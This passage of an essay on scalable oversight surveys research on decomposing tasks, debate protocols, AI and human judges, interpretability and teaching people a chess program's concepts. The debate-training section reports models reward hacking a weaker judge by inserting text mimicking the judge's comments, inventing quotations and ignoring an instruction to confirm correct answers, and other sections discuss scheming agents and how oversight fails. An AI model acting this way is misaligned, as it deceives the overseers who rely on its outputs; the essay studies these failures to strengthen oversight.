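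The system gave each move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to state one move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong.

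If a copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, a single vote per move would leave practically no chance of a perfect game. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs just slightly more votes per move.

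Voting worked because the errors were close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. It also helped that Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into moves, and that the next copy of the model needed to know only the position of the disks. Few real tasks can be divided into steps that pass on so little information.

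*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests a puzzle less suited to this method. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of *n* pieces along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy and split the task into single moves, but o4-mini failed beyond *n* = 11, which takes only 143 moves. The model made almost no mistakes on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. On those moves *p* is below one half, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

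This is a real case of errors that every checker misses, at least when all the checkers are copies of one model. Different models made mistakes on largely different moves, so a checker built on another model might have caught many of these errors. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model play out the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice that a bad move led nowhere. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle at *n* = 13, or 195 moves. So the smallest possible parts aren't always best, and a part should be big enough for a mistake inside it to show.

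### When people judge the parts

Neither puzzle involved a human judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether decomposition helps people contribute. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and stated its confidence in each answer. People recruited online then answered the smaller questions on which its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

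With the method, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than for unaided people on questions about long texts and 10 points higher on questions that needed a web search, but 41.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Xu and colleagues tried the method only on the 191 questions where the AI was least confident, so each of these figures is based on a few dozen questions at most. Over the full test set, the best mixture of AI answers and answers obtained with the method was right 69.2% of the time, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that difference from chance, and its participants weren't experts.

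For oversight, the most worrying result was on detecting deception, where splitting the questions brought no gain on any of the three sets. People had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was acting suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions about gardening, and nobody got to judge the AI's behavior. An overseer should therefore check that answering the parts would settle the original question, and shouldn't let the system under suspicion decide how to divide it.

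### Why fuzzy tasks resist

Each move in a puzzle is right or wrong, and a puzzle is solved if every move is right. Fuzzy tasks, such as writing a housing policy, lack both properties. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a serious obstacle to using decomposition where AI safety most needs it, for example in judging that a new AI agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

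First, some of the parts are fuzzy too. One might be deciding how much we can infer about the new agent from an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model. Experts may disagree about this as they do about the main question. Bowkis and colleagues grant that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true.

The other difficulty would remain even if people judged every part perfectly. Unlike the parts of a proof, which combine by logic, each part of a safety assessment gives a probability, and how to combine probabilities depends on whether the uncertainties behind them are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each of which gives some evidence that the new agent isn't scheming. Suppose an overseer starts at even odds, and each paper alone doubles the odds in the agent's favour. If the papers are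 independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming drops to about 0.1%.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. This is about fifty times higher than 0.1%, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

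Papers can share a weakness because the same AI model wrote them, the same reviewers approved them, or they use the same methods. Some of these connections are hard to spot, and a connection can run through a group of papers even when no two of them seem related. An overseer could rely on a few key papers instead of hundreds, but would then have to trust whoever picked them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods don't adequately solve this problem.

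They support their case with argument rather than experiment, and correlated evidence is a problem for human committees too. But they expect it to be worse in AI-written research, because copies of one model share blind spots and training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. An overseer can act on this argument before adding up favourable reports, by listing the assumptions that several of them share and asking what support would remain if each assumption were false.

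### Asking experts what the answer is not

Some tasks can't be broken into steps, but the expertise needed to judge them is spread across several people. A puzzling illness may involve the heart, the lungs and the immune system, and there may be no single doctor who can tell whether an AI's diagnosis is right. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from answers that only rule out a possibility.

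Every case has *K* possible answers, and one specialist is responsible for each answer. For each case, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer is in that specialist's field. The specialist usually says no. The overseer then counts how often the AI chose an answer that the specialist ruled out.

With four options, each case has three wrong ones, and a "no" rules out one of them at random. If the AI is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist has ruled out the very option it chose. So if this happens in 10% of cases, the AI must be wrong in about 30%. In general, if *q* is the share of cases in which the AI avoids the rejected option, its estimated accuracy is

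*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

A rejection carries less information than a full answer. For an AI that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, it takes nearly four rejections to match the precision of one full answer, and that number rises steeply with more options or a weaker AI. On summaries of medical papers, the method estimated an AI's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% estimated from full answers. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, it estimated 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers, and the margin of error was very wide. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 70 rejections to match one full answer when there are 16 options and accuracy is about 20%.

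Yin and colleagues also used the rejections to guide an automatic search for better arrangements of AI agents, and the arrangements it found beat several standard hand-made designs. However, they generated all the rejections from known answers, so they didn't test the method with real specialists, who can be biased or unsure. The method also requires tasks with a fixed list of options. It estimates how often a system is right, which helps someone decide whether to release it, but a doctor can't use it to check whether a particular diagnosis is correct.

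### Splitting the model

Someone who must judge the system itself may want to take the model apart, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts. Its internal state at each point of its computation is an activation, a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the usual explanation that the model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap.

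A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the patterns mixed together in a model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and has to rebuild each activation by adding up just a few of them. Many of these patterns match something people recognise, such as a place or a point of grammar, although the training doesn't reward this. A person or another AI has to label each pattern afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

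An attribution graph then shows which features contributed to which others on the way to an answer. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld recount, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model produced "Austin", which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To test this hypothesis, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, and the feature had stood for something like "cities in the south", they would have had no reason to expect that answer.

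The graph is limited in an important way because it describes a substitute network, which the researchers trained to imitate the original while keeping its own components visible. Two networks can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently inside, so the graph may contain steps that the original never takes. The swapping test reduces this worry, since "Sacramento" came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld consider this test the best standard available, but note that the features being swapped still belong to the substitute. Each graph also takes a great deal of human work and covers only one prompt. It can help explain a particular answer, but a release decision concerns millions of answers that nobody has seen.

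How much such methods explain also depends on whether the labels are right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used AI agents to test labels for features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each label, an agent wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, looked at the results, and revised the label up to four times. A revised label performed best for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which AI revised the labels.

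Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The contest compared one original label with up to four revised ones, and with four, a revised label would win 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The individual cases are more convincing. One feature was originally labeled as knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but testing showed that the feature responded mostly to informal French. "Coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research described another feature about equally well, so that feature may have no single meaning. An overseer reading a graph should therefore ask whether anyone has tested its labels on new text, especially the labels the explanation depends on.

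If a feature reliably affects the output but no label fits it, that is a reason to revise the diagnosis of complexity. The obstacle may instead be an alien concept, in which case smaller parts won't help. It may be better to teach people the pattern through examples, or to try a verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

### Signs that a split has failed

The clearest sign of a bad split is that every part passes its check but the final answer is wrong. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes an AI system that had to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, a Scottish earl. The model in charge of splitting the question should have asked for the earl's father and then for the father's mother, but a small model in that role asked for the earl's mother instead. The agent that looked up the answers did its job properly, and the final answer was still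 wrong. Checking the parts could not have caught this error, so someone has to check the split itself.

An overseer can look for such failures by judging a few complete outputs. The railway's managers might follow twenty journeys across the network and compare the share that go well with the share predicted from the results for each area. If each area handles 99% of trains properly and a journey crosses five areas, about 95% of journeys should go well. If only 80% do, the problem is in the connections between areas or in the way the managers divided the network.

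Lost context shows up differently, in judgements of individual parts that are sensible but wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, which the chapter makes clear is for a dance. Wu and colleagues' model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. To test for this problem, the overseer can give the same part to two judges, one with the surrounding material and one without. If their verdicts often differ, the parts are too small. Sometimes, though, parts of any size will miss something that only the whole reveals. Wu and colleagues mention a resentment that builds up over a whole novel through details too minor for any chapter summary. A slow fraud spread over thousands of small payments would escape an auditor in the same way.

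Errors may also cluster where someone brings the parts together. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) locates mistakes in the records of AI agents that search for information and write up an answer. Searching took up many of the steps, but mistakes were much more frequent per step when the agent made a decision or composed the final answer. An overseer who spreads reviewers evenly over the parts will have too few of them at these points. The study also found mistakes in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the parts were sound. Reviewers should record where each error entered, even if it did no harm, because the same kind of error may spoil the result of another task.

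Sometimes the split is sound but produces more parts than the available people can judge. Checking a random sample will show roughly how many parts are bad, but not which ones. An overseer who needs to find the one bad part among thousands can use debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. Each system has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument.

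## If the parts are still too many or too hard: having AI systems argue before a judge

Suppose the railway's managers can't spare enough dispatchers to judge all 300 areas of the timetable. They could use debate, in which one AI system defends the timetable, another attacks it, and a dispatcher acts as judge. Debate is meant to work even if the managers trust neither system, whereas simply asking a second system to find the worst area would require them to trust that system.

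### How a debate narrows the dispute

The defender claims that the timetable can absorb a five-minute delay. To support this, it splits the network into ten regions and claims that each can absorb the delay. The critic picks the region that looks weakest. The defender splits that region into ten districts, the critic picks one of those, and so on. Each round makes the disputed piece ten times smaller, so five rounds are enough to narrow 60,000 decisions to one, such as sending a twelve-coach train to wait in a particular siding, where a dispatcher can look up whether the train fits.

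If the timetable is sound, the critic has no real fault to point to, and the dispatcher should reject its objection whichever piece the debate ends on. If the timetable has a fault, each level of the breakdown contains at least one bad piece, and a critic that can find it will win. The dispatcher has to judge one small piece, and to agree in each round that the whole is sound if its parts are.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) imagine a debate about a large change to a computer program, though real arguments digress more than this one. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different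 version. A person can check the version number without having read the program.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, mainly as a way to train AI systems. The winner of each debate gets a reward, and if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the systems should learn to argue honestly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the mathematical analogy behind the proposal. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class thought to contain problems far too hard for such a judge alone. An overseer can also hold a debate about a single answer without training anything, and most experiments have tested this simpler use.

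### False arguments that nobody can pin down

Unlike perfect debaters, real ones miss some faults, and a dishonest defender can take advantage of that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with factoring. Let *x* be the product of two prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. The defender claims that *x* is itself prime. Both systems can run a quick test that shows this is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

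The defender now splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. To win, the critic must pick that interval, then the right tenth of it, and so on down to the factor. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on that difficulty. So the critic can only guess. It will probably pick an interval with no factor in it, and the judge will find that the defender was right about that interval.

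This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits a false case into parts so that one part is wrong, and neither side can find which. It also occurs outside number theory, and it arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. A critic might have good general reasons to think a long safety argument fails, but be unable to identify the faulty step.

#### Asking for probabilities instead of the fault

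Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to find the fault:

1. The prover splits its claim into parts.
2. The estimator, who takes the critic's place, gives a probability that each part is true.
3. The prover picks one part and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this on the chosen part until it is small enough for a person to judge.
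5. In each round the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one interval contains a factor, so each has a 90% chance of containing none. The prover doesn't know which interval has the factor either. If it picks an interval and says that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing from the false argument.

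The mathematical guarantee depends on several assumptions. An honest prover must be able to split its argument into parts that it can answer. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts rarely overturn the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could make the protocol useless for some questions.

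The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of parts per round. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and assumes that the person's final judgement is correct. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

#### Picking a part at random

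*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, the critic uses a suitable random draw to pick a part to dispute.

Suppose a defender says that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption, and everyone agrees that a majority would be enough. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of catching an error, and sixteen independent picks raise that to about 99%. If the defender had claimed only 50 papers, one error would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check them all, so the rules forbid such arguments. The factoring argument is weak in the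 same way, because a single factor overturns it.

This critic doesn't have to locate the fault, and the guarantee holds for each question separately. But if the papers themselves have to be split, the chance of reaching an error in one run falls to about one in 16 after two levels of splitting and one in 64 after three. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about how people judge is the answers they give.

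Trained systems may not behave as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate with language models on reasoning tasks over long texts. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Do judges decide better after a debate?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five experiments, 507 people chose the statement they believed, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. The adviser was a copy of the same model,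 defending a statement the researchers had assigned.

| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes (*p* = 0.028) |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No (*p* = 1.0) |
| Groups of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes (*p* = 0.028) |
| Groups of people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes (*p* = 0.028) |
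| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes (*p* = 0.044) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (*p* = 0.068) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes (*p* = 0.041) |

The result for people is encouraging, but its *p*-value makes it look more secure than it is. The people who read a debate started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their improvement may just be a return to chance. Afterwards, they scored about nine points higher than the people who had a single adviser. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a gap that size between such groups could easily be luck. The voting results aren't independent confirmation, because they come from counting existing answers in a new way.

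Even the best result, 65.3%, is a poor basis for an important decision. GPT-5.2 without a debate was right more often than any group of people after a debate, probably because many of the facts were in its training data. An overseer choosing a judge should compare how often each candidate is right after the debate, not how much each improves, because a large improvement may only reflect low accuracy at the start.

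### Why debate helps some judges and not others

#### Whether the debaters have information the judge lacks

Much of the early evidence on debate comes from questions about short stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judges hadn't. Debate can help in this setting simply because a debater can tell the judge about a passage that settles the question.

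Two earlier studies tested debate with people, using questions from the same collection. The 2022 study found no benefit, but the 2023 study found one. It gives three explanations for the difference: its judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and could continue the debate until they were ready to decide.

An overseer facing complexity can usually see all the information but can't follow it, like the railway's managers with their timetable. Experiments in which the text is hidden from the judge show that debate can pass on missing facts, but they are much weaker evidence about whether debate helps someone check a difficult argument they can already see.

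#### Whether the critic knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied cases where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Each side could choose its position, so neither had to defend an answer it considered false.

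Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the model that proposed the answer. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings, even though the stronger model was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five. Debate helped where the critic was also better than the judge at telling whether a given answer was right.

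The judges also behaved differently. In the three successful pairings, they nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the other judges, did so in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, because it had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models, but an overseer can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

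Carro and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their mixed results with AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, while small open models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. One of the small models, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

#### Whether the systems may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 hard questions on which two strong AI advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. When the advisers had to keep defending their original answers, weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Judges who read two sets of arguments written without any exchange between the advisers were right 57.0% of the time.

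Jiang and colleagues' alternative, disagreement resolution, raised the average to 62.1%. Each adviser reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. It then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The advisers stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives a verdict.

However, the judge contributed very little here, because the advisers agreed in nearly every case and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never noticed. Following the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6%, although an overseer wouldn't always know which adviser was better.

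The method assumes both advisers are broadly honest. Jiang and colleagues think dishonest systems would defeat an ordinary debate too, but a debate at least gives one side a reason to attack a false answer. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage with stronger judges, and debate did about three points better. It therefore seems best suited to hard factual questions where the overseer worries more about mistakes than deception.

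#### Whether the judge already leans towards an answer

Overseers often know which answer the system prefers, and that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. With its help they answered 71% correctly, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answers.

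Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did not do significantly better overall, but they did do better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it matters because an overseer's job is to catch the system's errors. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were false, so growing confidence is a bad reason to end a debate.

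### Training systems with debate

Judging is harder when a system is trained on the judge's verdicts, because the system may learn to please the judge instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind by training a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model acted as judge without seeing the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so they could tell when the judge was fooled.

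Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, declared problems flawed, and inserted text made to look like the judge's own comments. By 30% of the way through training, it inserted such text about 90% of the time. The rewards from the judge kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both defender and critic, with the critic gaining whatever the defender lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The two-point gain is small, but with debate the accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That is valuable when nobody has the correct answers, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

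The critic could fool the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but a critic may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in 100 words. The critic also ignored an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded for winning. An overseer shouldn't expect a request for honesty to outweigh the incentives.

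All of this concerned mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong. On tasks without clear-cut answers, a judge may find it much harder to tell a good argument from a persuasive one, and Kenton and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

### Setting up a debate

An overseer should first try debate on perhaps a hundred past cases whose answers are known. These should resemble the cases the overseer needs to decide and include plenty in which the system was wrong. The trial should compare the accuracy of the judge alone, the judge after a debate, the critic's own verdicts, and accepting the system's answer every time. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge alone, debate probably won't help. If the judge after a debate does worse than accepting the system's answer every time, the overseer needs a different judge or a different method.

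**A person or an AI model as judge.** A person makes more sense for a few important decisions, especially if the overseer suspects that a model would share the debaters' blind spots. Thousands of routine cases require an AI judge, but the evidence doesn't support using one without testing it first. Either kind of judge should record an answer before the debate and, if possible, not know which answer the system prefers.

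Several people should read the debate and vote separately. In Carro and colleagues' study, discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Requiring groups of three AI judges built on the same model to reach a consensus significantly reduced their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Extra AI judges often add little even when they vote separately. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge managed 89.55%. Like dispatchers who share a blind spot, the judges make the same mistakes. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, the variance of the share who are wrong is

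*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*.

If the judges' errors are independent, using three judges reduces this variance to a third of its value for one judge. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, three judges reduce it only to 87%, and seven to 83%. A mixture of models may do better. When Carro and colleagues drew panels of seven judges from five AI models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the gain.

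**Length.** A single short criticism is a good starting point, since Elasky and colleagues found that it gave the judge almost all the benefit of a longer debate. A rebuttal is worth adding if the trial shows that the judge accepts false objections. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one.

**When to stop.** The debate should end when it reaches a point that the judge can check without relying on either side, or when it reaches a limit set beforehand. If the critic insists that there is a fault but can't locate it, or if the judge is unsure, the overseer should record the case as unresolved and not as a win for the defender. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of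 judgements were that confident, so an overseer who accepts only confident judgements needs another way to handle the rest.

### Signs that the judge is being exploited

A debater that has learned to fool the judge leaves traces, most of which appeared in Kenton and colleagues' training runs:

- **Approval rises but accuracy doesn't.** The overseer can check this by mixing in cases with known answers throughout, because the trial at the start can't reveal what a system learns later.
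- **One side nearly always wins.** If the critic defeats correct and incorrect answers alike, the judge is responding to something other than the truth.
- **The arguments talk about the verdict.** A statement such as "The judge is convinced" has no place in a solution to a mathematics problem.
- **Quotations don't match the source.** Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the defender of misreading the question. A simple text search can catch invented quotations.
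- **Emphasis replaces argument.** The debaters used more bold type, capital letters and accusations when these worked on the judge.
- **The judge's reasons get shorter.** Without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.
- **The verdict depends on presentation.** The overseer can swap the order of the arguments, or cut both to the same length, and see whether the judge still reaches the same conclusion.

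If several of these signs appear, the overseer should stop using the verdicts as rewards and review the cases the judge has already approved. A longer debate would only give the debaters more chances to persuade the same judge.

Sometimes a debate fails even though nobody has fooled the judge. Two systems might narrow a dispute about an apple to the one quantity that predicts rot, but the fruit grower judging them still couldn't say who was right, having no concept for that quantity. The grower has to learn to recognise it before judging arguments about it.

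## If the cause is alien concepts: teaching them to people

When people lack a concept that a system uses, an overseer can try to teach it to them through examples. Children learn to recognise dogs this way, long before they can define one. The fruit grower might compare fifty apples that the system predicts will rot with fifty similar ones that it predicts will keep, and start to see the difference even without a name for it. This can only work if people are able to see and remember the pattern, which an overseer can't know without trying.

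The most complete attempt so far to teach people an AI's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the number of puzzles each grandmaster solved.

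### Finding a concept inside the program

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out many possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If some idea explains why that line is preferred, the network's activations should represent the idea more strongly along it than along the rejected lines.

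Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a direction in the space of activations that separates the two. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For each position, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *z*⁺<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ *v* · *z*⁻<sub>*t*,*j*</sub> for every *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*

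- *v* is the list of weights, which represents the concept.
- ‖*v*‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few numbers. Such a list is called sparse.
- *z*⁺<sub>*t*</sub> is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line.
- *z*⁻<sub>*t*,*j*</sub> is the activation after *t* moves of a rejected line that branches off at move *j*.
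- *v* · *z* is the concept's score for an activation.
- *T* is the length of the lines, and *J* is the latest point at which a rejected line may branch off.

A list of zeros would solve this problem as literally stated, so a working version has to require the preferred line to score higher by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and an activation has only three numbers. In one comparison, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (2, 3, 4). In another, the preferred line gives (3, 4, 2) and the rejected line gives (2, 2, 1). The smallest weights that satisfy both comparisons are (0, ½, 0), so the concept depends only on the second number. In AlphaZero, an activation from one of the searched layers has 16,384 numbers.

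Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the inequality points the other way.

A direction that separates some lines of play may still mean nothing, so Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that already have names. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same study, reports that the directions for a standard set of strategic themes gave the right ordering in 90% to 92% of new positions. Strengthening one of these directions inside the network also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, at least when the direction was a good one. The puzzle test matters more, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

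### Where unfamiliar concepts are likely to be

To find ideas that people might not have, Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from varied openings. They kept the 3,974 positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move and the choice made a difference. Both versions were better than any human player, but one was 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other, counting a draw as half a win. An idea that only the stronger version had mastered was likely to matter in these positions.

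They also had to decide which layers of the network to search. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The extra directions suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but nobody can infer the number of concepts from such a count.

Other research also points to the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested how well they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its activations. Their detectors were right up to 85% of the time in early layers, but only 50% to 65% of the time by the fifteenth of 18 layers, which is not far above guessing.

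Lomasov and colleagues conclude that processing becomes increasingly alien in the later layers. But a layer close to the output may instead have dropped information that the program no longer needs to choose a move, an explanation Schut suggests for a similar dip in AlphaZero. Failing to detect a human concept doesn't show that an alien one has replaced it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) also reports that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from that program's network. The later layers are a good place for an overseer to look for alien concepts, but the overseer shouldn't assume that everything there is alien.

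### Two filters

Most of the directions the search produced were useless for teaching, because some applied to only a single position and others represented ideas players already knew.

Schut and colleagues first filtered the candidates by whether they could be taught. For each one, they collected positions, which they call prototypes, in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to show how much any good teaching material would help.

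This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues link to the 20% rule for choosing the student. For the surviving concepts they plot, the student trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than the one trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student at least as much as tens of thousands of further rounds of ordinary training.

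The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights from *k* typical directions in human games, and then from *k* typical directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

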